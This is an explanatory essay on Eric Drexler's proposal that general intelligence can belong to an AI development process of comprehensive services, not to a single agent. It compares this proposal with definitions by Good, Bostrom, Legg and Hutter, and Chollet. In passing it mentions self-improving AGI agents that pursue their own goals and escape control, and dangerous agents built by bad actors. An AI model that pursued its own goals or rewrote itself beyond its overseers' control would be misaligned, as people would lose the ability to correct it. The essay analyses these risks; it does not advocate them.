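# General intelligence as a property of the AI development process

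## The claim and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that could handle nearly any intellectual task a person can. For most of the field's history, AI systems did one job each, such as playing chess or reading handwritten postcodes. People who wrote about AGI therefore tended to imagine a single system with the whole range of abilities. In 2019 K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that this range could instead belong to the process of developing AI systems. If that process can build a new system for whatever task comes up, it can get any task done, even if each system does only one thing.

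### One machine that does everything

The older picture goes back at least to the British mathematician Irving John Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine could design one better than itself, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He opened the paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", though he also worried about whether the machine would be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

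Most later writers on AI risk adopted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the idea. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. But he excluded companies and the scientific community. He wrote that although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and a single person outperforms them in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

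In a later paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom excluded such bodies because they are "not sufficiently integrated" to count as intellects. He allowed that specialised superintelligences might be feasible. He thought a general one would take initiative and make its own plans, so it might be better to think of it as an autonomous agent than as a tool. He also expected it to produce still more advanced superintelligence, partly by improving its own source code.

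These definitions all but assume that generality belongs to a single system. Good attributes every intellectual competence to one machine, and Bostrom adds that whatever has these competences must form a coherent mind. By these definitions, a laboratory that produces a chess program and then a speech recogniser does not have general intelligence, however many programs it adds, because the laboratory is not a mind and none of its programs is general. If general intelligence includes the ability to gain new abilities, the machine has to gain them itself, which is why self-improvement came to seem necessary.

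Bostrom's own position was looser than this by 2014, when his book *Superintelligence* included the idea of a "collective superintelligence". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, describes it as a group of smaller intellects that does especially well on tasks that can be split into parts, and that people can improve by adding members or organising them better. AISafety.info notes that Bostrom reserved the term for hypothetical systems far more powerful than any present human group. The literature therefore already covered intelligence spread over many parts, but included much less about the process that makes the parts, which Drexler emphasised.

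### The report of January 2019

Drexler (2019) set out the alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report of about two hundred pages published by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group where Bostrom also worked. Drexler wrote it as a series of Google Docs, which he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. As a result, its forty sections are only loosely connected, and he apologises in the preface for terms that shift from one section to another. A reader has to assemble the central claim from several places.

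Drexler (2018) gave the shortest version of the claim in a London talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, where he said that the C in CAIS (comprehensive AI services) "does the work of the G in AGI". "General", in the older usage, describes the breadth of one system, while "comprehensive" describes the breadth of a collection of services, including the service of developing new ones. That development service matters most, because any fixed set of services will eventually lack something somebody needs, and the development service can build it on request. Drexler even equates general intelligence with a general ability to develop capabilities. He said he gave up the word "general" because people who say AGI mean an AGI agent.

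The report usually describes the services as "asymptotically comprehensive." When a listener at the talk asked what "asymptotically" meant, Drexler replied that he was probably abusing the term. He meant a growing range of tasks and a rising level of skill at each, with no fixed ceiling. CAIS therefore describes a continuing expansion, and he did not claim that any existing set of services covered everything.

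The other half of Drexler's claim is that progress in AI does not require a general agent. He does not deny that developers can build general agents, or that some agents are useful. But he argues that AI research and development breaks into loosely coupled technical tasks, such as designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips. None of these requires competence at everything. He therefore treats general, self-transforming agents as potential (and potentially dangerous) products of AI development systems, rather than components the systems need.

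### Services, agents, training and use

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explains that a service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. The definition doesn't depend on how a system works inside. It excludes what an autonomous system might do without serving anyone, and Drexler thinks such a system is better described by its goals.

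"Agent" is harder to define. Drexler conceded in the talk that the term has no sharp definition, and roughly described an agent as a system that people best understand as directed toward goals, that does some planning, and that interacts with the world. A self-driving car fits this description and also provides a service, so the two categories overlap. He sets apart the AGI agent of the older literature, which has broad goals of its own and rewrites itself to pursue them better.

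His case relies heavily on the difference between training a system and using it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model does well on examples or in practice runs. When the finished model is in use, those numbers can stay fixed. Humans, by contrast, learn while they work, and Drexler thinks this has muddled the word "intelligent". People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because she can already solve hard problems. He imagines an expert who takes a drug that stops her forming long-term memories. She can still solve the problems, and people would still call her intelligent. Competence can therefore exist without the capacity to learn, and AI developers routinely separate the two. Each released version of a system can be a fixed piece of software. Developers can pool the experience of many copies, train an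 improved version centrally and send it out, as when the makers of self-driving cars learn from millions of miles of driving a day.

Shah doubted that this answers the usual worry. He pointed out that people who fear trained agents generally have in mind systems that keep learning or planning while in use, and that a system with access to an external memory might do so even after its developers stop training it. Drexler's wording allows for this, since he calls learning from experience "optional" in AI systems. Developers can separate training from use, but whether they will keep doing so depends on incentives and design.

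Two more terms became common only around or after the time Drexler was writing. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on very broad data and that many people then adapt to particular tasks. Fine-tuning is one way to adapt it, by training it a little further on a much smaller set of examples from the task. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and the spread of models that each do many jobs has since complicated his claim more than any other development.

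### Automating the work of development

In Drexler's account, a process that builds AI systems on request is a candidate for general intelligence, unlike an ordinary software company, because AI takes over more and more of the building. He supposes that advances in AI will allow machines to gradually automate and speed up all human tasks. The parts of AI research and development that machines do not yet perform are human tasks, so advances in AI will automate and speed up those parts too.

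The conclusion follows easily from the premise, so the argument depends entirely on the premise. Anyone who doubts that AI can take over every human task has no reason to accept that it will take over all of AI research. The argument does not specify when AI will take over the tasks or in what order. Drexler counts this as an advantage because the model does not depend on guesses about either.

Drexler could cite some early examples. By 2017, researchers had used automated search to find neural network designs, choose training settings, and discover new learning rules. In the talk, he said such systems already designed a core part of AI systems better than people did. He was more cautious in the report, where he acknowledged that people still had to define what each search could explore and expected this dependence on human insight to last for some time. He argued that narrow automation is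 enough to speed up AI development because it reduces the work needed to get from an idea to a test.

If AI tools take over more of AI development, better tools will produce better algorithms and training methods, which will be used to build still better tools. Drexler calls this recursive improvement and distinguishes it from an agent's self-improvement, because a shared stock of techniques improves and no single system has to rewrite itself. His account keeps Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but doesn't require a single machine at its centre.

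### A translator for a small language

Suppose a provincial health service wants its vaccination leaflets in a language that has perhaps twenty thousand speakers and that no translation system covers. AI might meet this need in two quite different ways.

In one, the health service already uses a general system for other work. Somebody gives it a grammar, a dictionary and a few hundred translated sentences, and it learns the language well enough to translate the leaflets. The same system does both the learning and the translating. If a request for another unfamiliar language arrives next month, it learns that one too.

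In the other, the health service sends its request to a development process. People or AI services within the process find out what the client needs: which dialect, whether spoken conversation matters as well as print, and how much harm a mistranslated dose could do. They collect texts and recordings and choose a method, perhaps fine-tuning a foundation model trained on related languages. They test the result with native speakers before releasing it. The client receives a translator that turns text in one language into text in another and does nothing else. It stays the same until the process issues an upgrade in response to reported errors. It can't handle the next unfamiliar language, so the process builds another translator. Most of these steps appear in Drexler's list of what AI development involves, which runs from interpreting requests and asking for clarification to testing, monitoring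 and upgrading.

The health service might not notice the difference, since it gets its leaflets either way. The general system can learn the next language itself, whereas a translator built by the development process is competent only in the languages it was built for, and the capacity to cover the next one belongs to the process. The two may also differ in speed and cost, which could decide the choice for a client in the middle of an outbreak. A process that takes two years to build any translator is a poorer substitute for a general system than one that takes an afternoon. Development capacity therefore has to include time and cost as well as the range of systems a process can produce.

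Drexler also uses translation as his model example of an AI service. He chose it because it is a bounded task with a clear end that still benefits from enormous knowledge. A system translates chemistry books better if it has knowledge of chemistry, and the same goes for history or human psychology. A system with a narrow task can therefore have broad knowledge, and Drexler argues that if developers optimise a translator for both quality and efficiency, it will use its computation only for translating. He adds that developing translators is also a bounded service. The small language is a harder case than the one he considered, however. He had in mind training on indefinitely large bodies of text, which a language with twenty thousand speakers does not have. A development process that succeeds anyway must get its competence from something other than a large number of examples.

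### Two questions

The claim raises two questions that people easily confuse. The first is whether the development process can be general even if no deployed system is, so that a client who needs the small language, or something stranger, can still get it. This is a question about capability, so evidence about what development processes can build, how fast and at what price is directly relevant.

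The other question is whether the danger goes along with the generality. Much of the appeal of Drexler's model to people who worry about AI is that a fixed translator with one job looks far less threatening than an agent that can learn anything and pursue its own ends. But a process that can build any system on request can build a harmful one. Drexler devotes a section to the risks of the services model, including that it could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to create. Speaking in London, he said that what scared him was such actors using growing AI capabilities. The relocation claim is the stronger thesis that if the generality lies in the process, so do its dangers. Someone could accept that a process can be general and still reject the relocation claim, for instance because a process with people at several stages is easier to stop than a single machine.

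## What "general intelligence" means when it belongs to a process

Drexler argues in his 2019 report that a development process can have general intelligence. He reasons that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and so to perform new tasks, and that each capability of an AI system is a service somebody could use. A service that can develop any new service therefore has this open-ended ability, and he concludes that it can count as general artificial intelligence.

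Drexler also has to explain why this ability can be separate from the capabilities it produces, since in people it never is. A person who learns to program keeps the new skill in the same brain that learned it, so learning to program seems quite different from programming a machine. Drexler thinks this difference disappears in computing, where developing a capability means building a system that has it, and the builder need not change. Sometimes the new code replaces the code that produced it, and it may be natural to call this self-modification, but Drexler considers it only one way to arrange the work, and often a poor one.

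The word "requires" in the argument's first step gives a necessary condition for general intelligence, but the conclusion treats that condition as sufficient. Driving requires eyesight, but a person with good eyesight may still be unable to drive. Similarly, a process might be able to develop every capability but be very bad at using them together, or take a century to develop each one. Drexler partly closes this gap near the end of the report, where he describes general intelligence as a capacity both to learn and to apply an indefinitely broad range of capabilities, and attributes it to services that are "integrated" and "extensible". On this fuller description, general intelligence belongs to the development process together with its products, and the products have to work together.

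### Learning and competence

The argument also depends on learning capacity being separable from competence. Psychologists make a distinction similar to the one between Drexler's intelligent child and his intelligent expert. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, describes Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid intelligence, a flexible ability to deal with new problems, and crystallized intelligence, a person's accumulated knowledge and skill. An adolescent may match an adult in fluid intelligence but have much less crystallized intelligence.

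Drexler's clearest AI example of the separation is reinforcement learning, in which a training program adjusts a system according to numerical rewards. The rewards shape the system's behaviour during training, but the finished system uses its skills without receiving any.

"General" can therefore describe either learning capacity or competence. A frozen system might be competent at nearly everything, while a process that can learn nearly anything might produce only a series of narrow systems. Drexler points out that even an ideal learning algorithm would only make each competence possible, because time, information and computing power are always limited. In his London talk, he doubted that it makes sense to train one system on everything at once. He asked what the reward would be for a system that had to learn organic chemistry, ancient Greek and robot tennis, and why anyone would think of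 that as one task.

His example of the expert taking a drug that blocks new long-term memories is less clear-cut than he suggests, though. She can still take in a problem she has never seen, hold it in mind for an hour and work out something new, so she does learn, but she can't keep what she learns. A fixed AI system might likewise pick up the rules of an unfamiliar language from a grammar in its input and lose them when the session ends. Shah's doubt about frozen systems therefore applies even to a system without an external memory.

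### Three claims of different strength

People who say that general intelligence can belong to a development process may mean any of three things. The definitional claim is that general intelligence is the open-ended ability to develop capabilities. The functional claim is that a development process and its products can together do whatever a general system could, though with some delay. The practical claim is that this makes a general system unnecessary. Drexler makes all three claims in different parts of the report, and a reader can easily mistake one for another.

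Calling a process generally intelligent because it can develop any capability does not show that such a process exists, or that separate capabilities, each available on request, add up to what a general system can do. Somebody has to notice that a task exists and describe it well enough for the process to start. Drexler acknowledges this drawback when he writes that services that develop other services have longer initial delays and need more specification of the task. A general system that has worked in a hospital for a year might notice an unreported problem with the vaccine records, but a process that waits for requests would not, unless an earlier client had asked for a service that looks for problems.

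The delay matters more for tasks that are rare or urgent. Suppose a process needs ten days to build a service that then takes an hour per job. If the job comes up a thousand times, the building time works out at about 14 minutes per job. If it comes up once, the client waits ten days for an hour's work. Drexler describes the delay as a cost of first use, which is reasonable for translation or face recognition. That description is less reassuring for a negotiation that takes an unexpected turn, where the new capability is useful only for the next few minutes. The functional claim is therefore most plausible where tasks repeat, and most of the disagreement is about the delay that the phrase "apart from some delay" sets aside.

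Even if the functional claim is true, the practical claim doesn't follow. Two tools that can do the same jobs may differ in price, speed and convenience, and buyers choose on those grounds. Drexler himself writes that what matters in practice is the scope, quality and reliability of AI services and how much time, cost and human effort it takes to get them. The functional claim leaves out most of those costs, so it doesn't imply that either option is cheaper. It implies at most that a general system would have no unique abilities.

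Drexler's practical claim is also narrower than it first appears. He argues only that people have no compelling reason to build AGI agents, and a general system need not rewrite itself or have goals of its own. He even thinks that the many people who want AGI will probably succeed in building it unless someone actively prevents it. A general system could therefore still appear, perhaps as a component of the process, even if no one needs one.

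### How long the process may take

In psychology, H. Woodrow had earlier defined intelligence in a similar way, as "the capacity to acquire capacity". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) praises this wording because it shifts attention from the results of training to the process. The paper adds that people tend to call children gifted because they learn fast, not because they know a lot.

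Legg and Hutter also quote Woodrow, and ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid. They conclude that the disagreement is about time scale. One person may expect an intelligent agent to manage a task at once, another after a short period of learning, and another only eventually. Legg and Hutter attribute immediate success to experience, and think eventual success might take very little intelligence, since an agent could try a vast number of solutions until one worked.

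A definition that mentions only the ability to develop capabilities would include some processes that few people would call intelligent. One such process would work through every possible computer program, shortest first, giving each a little more running time on every pass, and try the results on the client's task. Given unlimited time, it would find any system that the client could recognise as a success. But the health service would need its vaccination leaflets long before the process found a system that could produce them.

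*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, addresses a related problem. It uses "AGI" for a system that reaches the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. But people could in principle reach ASI level on any task by inventing ASI and giving it the task, and no system could exceed a human standard that included this option. The report therefore limits the human group to tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

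Drexler's definition also needs a budget, because without one humanity would already count as having every kind of superintelligence it will ever build. Adding a budget makes general intelligence a matter of degree, so a process with greater development capacity has more of it. This claim is weaker than Drexler's equivalence, but it can be tested.

### What Legg and Hutter's formula gives a process

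Legg and Hutter's own definition is the most exact of the rivals. In words, intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is any rule that takes the whole history of its observations, rewards and actions so far and gives the next action. An environment is a rule that returns the next observation and a reward. The agent and the environment take turns, and one turn each makes a cycle. The score of an agent $\pi$ is

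$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

The sum runs over $E$, the set of all environments $\mu$ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most, but complex ones still have some weight.

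Nothing in the formula depends on how the agent works. Legg and Hutter allow it to be a program or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. A development process can therefore be an agent in this sense if somebody connects it to the environment. Suppose it spends the first $k$ cycles gathering data, builds a specialised system, and lets that system choose every action from then on. To the environment, this is one agent with one history. Its expected total is

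$$V_\mu^{\text{process}} = \mathbf{E}(r_1 + \dots + r_k) + \mathbf{E}(r_{k+1} + r_{k+2} + \dots)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward in cycle $i$. Compare this with a general agent that performs well from the start. If the specialised system does just as well from cycle $k+1$ onwards, the process falls behind only by the reward it missed while building.

How much reward the process misses depends on when the environment gives it. If the process spends its first ten cycles building and collects no reward during them, it loses one hundredth of the available reward in an environment that gives a competent agent 0.001 in each of a thousand cycles. If the environment instead gives one half in the first cycle, a quarter in the next, an eighth in the next and so on, the process can collect at most 1/1024 of the total. The gap between the process and the general agent is the weighted sum of these losses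 over all environments.

Legg and Hutter use a similar comparison to introduce the question of timing, before they cap the total reward. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the totals are about 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640 and leads from then on. Legg and Hutter consider a fixed discount on later rewards but reject it because it would build one time horizon into the definition. At a discount factor of 0.95 per cycle, about 98 per cent of the value of a steady reward lies in the first 80 cycles, so a process that took that long to build anything would score almost nothing. With the cap, how much a late start lowers the score depends on the environment.

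The formula can score a process too highly because it counts cycles and ignores clock time. The environment waits for the agent's next action however long the agent computes, so a six-month training run between two cycles doesn't lower the score, because only interaction with the environment uses up reward. A real client would have to wait those six months, so even if a process had a high score, that would not establish the functional claim.

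A finished product scored alone does much worse. A translator earns reward in the few environments that call for its translations and little elsewhere. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless without considerable human intervention. But if the agent is Deep Blue together with its engineers, the intervention happens inside the agent, which can cope with the new rules after a delay. Genewein and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. They say the theory's ideal agent should be compared with a model's architecture plus its training algorithm, scored over its whole lifetime, and not with the trained model. This is close to scoring the development process.

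Two reservations limit the formula's usefulness. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to justify the weights. Different weights might change how a slow builder ranks against a quick generalist. Legg and Veness (2011) also concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only in the limit, so it is hard to turn into a practical test. The formula shows that a process can have general intelligence, but it does not provide a score for any actual laboratory.

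### Efficiency in place of performance

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill. He defined a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the new tasks. He argued that developers with unlimited data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but has almost no power to generalise. Such a system's skill reveals little about its own intelligence. For a finished product, the credit for turning priors and experience into skill belongs to the developers and their tools.

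Chollet's measure, like Drexler's definition, applies to the process, but it also takes into account how much data the process needs. Suppose two laboratories each build a translator for the small language, and native speakers can't tell the results apart. One laboratory used three hundred translated sentences and the other used three million. By Chollet's measure the first process is far more intelligent, assuming both began with similar knowledge. A process that could build any system, but only from huge numbers of examples, would fit Drexler's definition and score badly on Chollet's measure. It would also fail when few examples exist, which is when people want general intelligence.

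*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) offers a way to keep both measures. It separates a stock, the useful structure $C_u$ that a system already has, from a flow, the rate at which the system gains more for the energy it spends:

$$I_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\Delta C_u}{W_{\text{diss}}}$$

Here $\Delta C_u$ is the useful structure gained during a period of learning and $W_{\text{diss}}$ is the work dissipated, roughly the energy used up. A deployed system that no longer learns has $\Delta C_u = 0$, so its efficiency is zero, but it keeps its stock and the intelligence that goes with it. In Drexler's model, the products hold much of the stock and the flow comes from the process. A fixed product can therefore be intelligent by one measure and not the other, so people who disagree about whether a released model is "really" intelligent may mean different quantities.

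A process also needs a different kind of test. Legg and Hutter call an ordinary IQ test static because it measures what someone can do now. In a dynamic test, the examiner gives feedback after each attempt and watches how quickly the subject improves. Dynamic tests of people are expensive and open to bias from the tester, but Legg and Hutter thought the tester could be automated for machines. A client can use a static test to check whether a translator works, but needs a dynamic test to find out how well the process would handle the next language.

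*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, finds that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them. It finds that Chollet's approach may be so strict that its benchmark, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, measures aptitude for that kind of puzzle. It also notes that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. The development process Drexler describes is therefore not disqualified for waiting for clients to make requests.

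### Definitions that allow for groups

Several recent definitions include the kinds of group that Bostrom's early one excluded. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of interacting instances. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) goes further with "patchwork AGI", in which general capability arises from a network of AI agents with complementary skills. In its example, a group of agents divides up and completes a financial analysis that no member could do alone. How capable such a network becomes depends on standard ways for agents to communicate and on how easily agents can take over work from people.

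Patchwork AGI is a system-level definition, but unlike Drexler's, it doesn't require a service that creates new agents. A patchwork combines existing agents, and without such a service it would eventually meet a task that no combination of them could do. But a process that builds excellent tools that can't communicate has no patchwork. Drexler's full wording requires both integration, which the patchwork supplies, and extension to new tasks, which the development process supplies.

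*Pathways to AGI* (2026) uses the management theorist Stafford Beer's model of organisations to argue that coordination is easy to underrate. The model has five functions. One is carried out by the units that do the organisation's work, and another is coordination between those units. An AI model that writes fluent code and plans is a capable working unit, but that is no evidence that the organisation around it can regulate itself or look ahead. On this view, the general intelligence of a development process depends on how people and machines have organised it as well as on how good its tools are.

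### Three hard cases

Suppose a library held ten million skills and an index that found the right one for each request, but had no way to add new skills. Its clients might go for years without noticing a limit, and it would come close to general intelligence under a definition based on competence. Drexler and Chollet both have grounds to reject that label, since the library can't acquire new skills. Legg and Hutter argue that a library isn't intelligent just because it contains a lot of knowledge, since an agent must be able to use its knowledge effectively for some purpose. The index meets that condition only for known purposes.

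Their formula is less strict than their reply because it depends only on behaviour. A table listing the best action for every possible history up to some enormous length could score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The table would need the right response to each unfamiliar environment after each possible run of experience, so it would behave exactly like a learner, but whoever compiled it would have done the learning in advance. The library of skills has no such entries. A mechanism added to it that combined old skills to meet unforeseen requests would be a small development process, and the case for calling the library generally intelligent would depend on that mechanism.

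Drexler observes that today's superhuman competencies already belong to organisations, because specialists can learn chemistry, finance and engineering in parallel and then divide the work. A large drug company can take on tasks it has never done by hiring, training and building, so on his definition it has a good deal of general intelligence, as companies did long before computers. But each employee is a general learner, so the company's generality is neither surprising nor artificial. The same is true of an AI laboratory in which engineers decide what to build, invent the method and judge the result. Drexler's claim is about AI only to the extent that the process could still handle as wide a range of tasks if people did less of this work. A test should therefore examine how that range changes as people withdraw, and the present range of a well-staffed laboratory is weak evidence for the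 claim.

The last case is a general learner that has learned nothing yet. It can't translate a sentence or add two numbers, so Good's definition, which requires superior performance at every intellectual activity, excludes it. Yet AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score under Legg and Hutter's formula, is such a learner. It starts without experience of its environment, and its score measures its performance over a lifetime. No computer can run it exactly. A realistic learner would count as general only if it could become competent quickly, and it would still need someone to supply information and some way of knowing when it had succeeded.

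People who count an untrained learner as generally intelligent have little reason to exclude a development process that has not built anything yet. Both lack competence now and can produce it later. The learner adds the new competence to itself, while the process puts it into a separate product. Drexler's point about skulls is that this difference in location shouldn't matter. His critics can answer that location affects later learning. A learner that keeps its competence in one place can use what it knows about chemistry when it studies medicine, but a process gets that benefit only if it passes competence from one product to the next.

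### Whether a process can be intelligent at all

A remaining objection is that calling a process intelligent is a category mistake, because intelligence belongs to whoever does the thinking, just as fitness belongs to a runner and not to a race. Legg and Hutter's survey gives the objection some support, since nearly every definition they found treats intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with something outside itself.

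Part of the trouble is that "process" is used in two ways. Chollet uses it for an activity. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer commentary, quotes him as saying that intelligence is a process and skill its output, and suggests he may mean that the process is the acquisition of skill. A development process in Drexler's sense is more like a workshop. It includes people, computers, code, stored data and habits of working, and it persists between requests. A client can ask it for something and get a response. It is therefore closer to something that performs an activity than to the activity itself, although Drexler makes this less clear by writing that the general capacity to develop services "is not itself a thing or an agent".

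A process needs a boundary to count as an individual, and where the boundary is drawn affects whether the process counts as generally intelligent. The process that built the small-language translator might include only the laboratory's software, or it might also include the engineers, the native speakers who tested the drafts, or the health official who explained which dialect people speak. Each addition makes the process more general and less artificial. This uncertainty is no reason to deny that a process can be intelligent, since it also arises for a scientist with a notebook and a research team. But a claim that an AI development process has general intelligence means little until its author states who and what the process includes.

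Some people call something "intelligent" only if it has a mind, meaning that it understands what it is doing or wants something. A network of development services may have no mind, and Drexler accepts that. He says integrated services differ from the familiar picture of AGI mainly in terminology, in being more concrete, and in dropping the assumption that general intelligence must act as a single agent. People who require a mind can reject the definitional claim and still accept the functional one, which is about whether the health service can get a translator in time, whatever we call the process that builds it.

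## How a development process supplies a system for a task nobody has met

Suppose someone requests a translator from a development process that has many services but none for that language. The process has to determine whether an existing service is good enough and, if not, how much work a new one needs. Drexler describes a search through a space of tasks, followed by slower and more resource-intensive ways of producing a service if the search finds nothing suitable.

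### Finding the nearest service

Drexler pictures all tasks as points in a "task space", with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region, which he calls a tile. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles represents services nobody has developed yet. The picture helps people think about broad ability, and it might also offer a way to build systems that have it, if software can work out where a task lies and look up the services nearby. He thinks the picture would still be useful if engineers found a better way to do the lookup.

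The lookup he has in mind uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to an item such as an image, a sentence or a product. Training adjusts the network until similar items get similar lists, so the numbers work like map coordinates, except that there may be thousands of them. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q,k) = \frac{q \cdot k}{|q|\,|k|}$$

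Here $q$ is the list for the request and $k$ is the list for a service. The top of the fraction multiplies each number in $q$ by the matching number in $k$ and adds the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, and it is usually close to 0 for two lists of many numbers chosen at random.

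The table below gives an invented example with three coordinates. Learned coordinates seldom have such tidy meanings.

| Item | Translation | Medicine | Images | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request: vaccination leaflets in the small language | 4 | 3 | 0 | |
| Translator of medical records between two major languages | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Translator of street signs in photographs | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.64 |
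| Tumour detector for scans | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.36 |

The medical translator ranks well ahead, but it can't translate a word of the small language, because no coordinate represents which language a service covers. Drexler suggests that embeddings should encode much more, including the kind of output, the delay a client can accept and whether errors would endanger anyone. He also suggests training task and service embeddings together, using records of how well each service did each task, so that distance predicts performance. But no such records exist for a task that nobody has met, so the prediction is least reliable where there is no service yet, and the process has to test even a very close match.

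Speed is less of a problem. Drexler cites an algorithm that can find a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds on one processor. Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. A process can look up a service while a system is running, or developers can do it once and build the chosen service into a product that will handle many similar tasks.

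Similar matching also happens inside neural networks. In one translation model that Drexler describes, a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands. Because matching works both inside a network and across a shop's catalogue, he concludes that it probably works for whole services too. This is reasonable evidence that a process can find a suitable service if it has one, but weaker evidence that it can tell when it has none, because a lookup returns the nearest item even when that item is useless.

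### Filling a gap

A near match can still save a lot of work. The process can fine-tune it for the new task, or reuse its architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections) and train a new network from scratch. For the small language, the process might start with a translator for related languages.

Drexler also expects help from metalearning, in which a system learns from many tasks how to learn new ones. He calls a metalearning system a "broad but high-latency tile". It is broad because it covers every task it could learn, and high-latency because the client has to wait for training before getting a result. The first use also takes data and computing power. The delay can be very short for small extensions, however. Some image classifiers add a category by storing the embedding of one labelled picture and then matching later pictures to the closest stored embedding.

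Tasks that metalearning can't handle go to research systems, which search through architectures, training methods and data sets. Drexler pictures these systems as tiles that are broader still and need more resources. Research tasks such as recommending an architecture or choosing a training method have their own task spaces and specialised services, so the process can find research tools in much the same way as it finds a translation service.

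Here is how the layers might look for the small language, with invented times and costs:

| Layer | What the process does | Wait | Development cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing service | Sends the leaflets to a translator that already covers the language | Seconds | None |
| Adaptation | Fine-tunes a translator for related languages | One day | $200 |
| Research | Searches for a method that works with only a few hundred sentences | Three months | $50,000 |

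The next client with a similar request finds a finished service, so the process covers more tasks as people use it. The average development cost per request depends on how often no existing service fits. If 950 out of 1,000 requests match an existing service, 45 need adaptation and 5 need research, development costs $259,000, or $259 per request. The five research projects account for more than 96 per cent of the total. Most clients would find the process fast and cheap, but it would cover every task only if somebody were willing to pay for the few slow, expensive requests.

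### From a request to an upgraded product

The layers describe how the process gets a system that can do the task. It also has to find out what the client wants and look after the system once it is in use. Drexler lists eight development tasks:

- modelling what people care about
- working out what a request means
- proposing ways to meet it
- asking the client about anything unclear
- building the system and testing it
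- watching how it performs in use
- weighing what its users report
- upgrading it and testing the new version

He expects the stages of development to overlap and repeat.

A development process can start modelling human concerns before it has a client. Drexler proposes training models on news, law, fiction and other records of what people approve of, which would give the process some sensible starting assumptions. For example, a health service might ask only for leaflets in a certain language, but the process should already treat a wrong dose as a worse error than an awkward sentence.

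The process interprets the request by turning it into an objective with limits. Drexler says conventional objectives limit a system's purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. The translator might have permission to draft translations of approved leaflets, but not to send the drafts to patients or keep any personal details it finds.

The process can then suggest ways to do this, such as translating directly from the national language or going through a related language that has more written text. Another option is to assemble leaflets from sentences that native speakers have already approved, which would make a garbled dose much less likely but cover fewer subjects. The health service may not have known about this last option, and learning of it can change what the service asks for.

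Drexler suggests that a development process should ask people for advice when it predicts that they will care about something but can't predict what they would approve. For example, a leaflet for pregnant women might need a word that some elders consider rude. A model of human concerns could flag the problem without being able to determine which word the clinic should use.

The process builds the new system by combining general components and training methods with things it has built before. In Drexler's account, developers train the system on data for the task, measure how well it does the task and revise it. The small-language translator might combine a fine-tuned model with an existing tool that checks whether the numbers in a translation match the original.

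Testing is harder because there is so little data. If the process has three hundred translated sentences and keeps a hundred for testing, it can train on only two hundred. Even if the translator gets all hundred test sentences right, its true error rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, about 70 per cent of forty-sentence leaflets would contain at least one error. The health service would still need a native speaker to read every draft, however little the translator cost to build.

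After release, the process has to detect when the translator stops working well. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) gives the example of a service that plans a route and predicts the travel time. Another service compares the prediction with the actual time, and a growing difference indicates to engineers that the planner needs retraining. A translation service could similarly predict how many corrections a reviewer will make. If reviewers make far more corrections than predicted when leaflets for a new vaccine arrive, the translator probably lacks the vocabulary.

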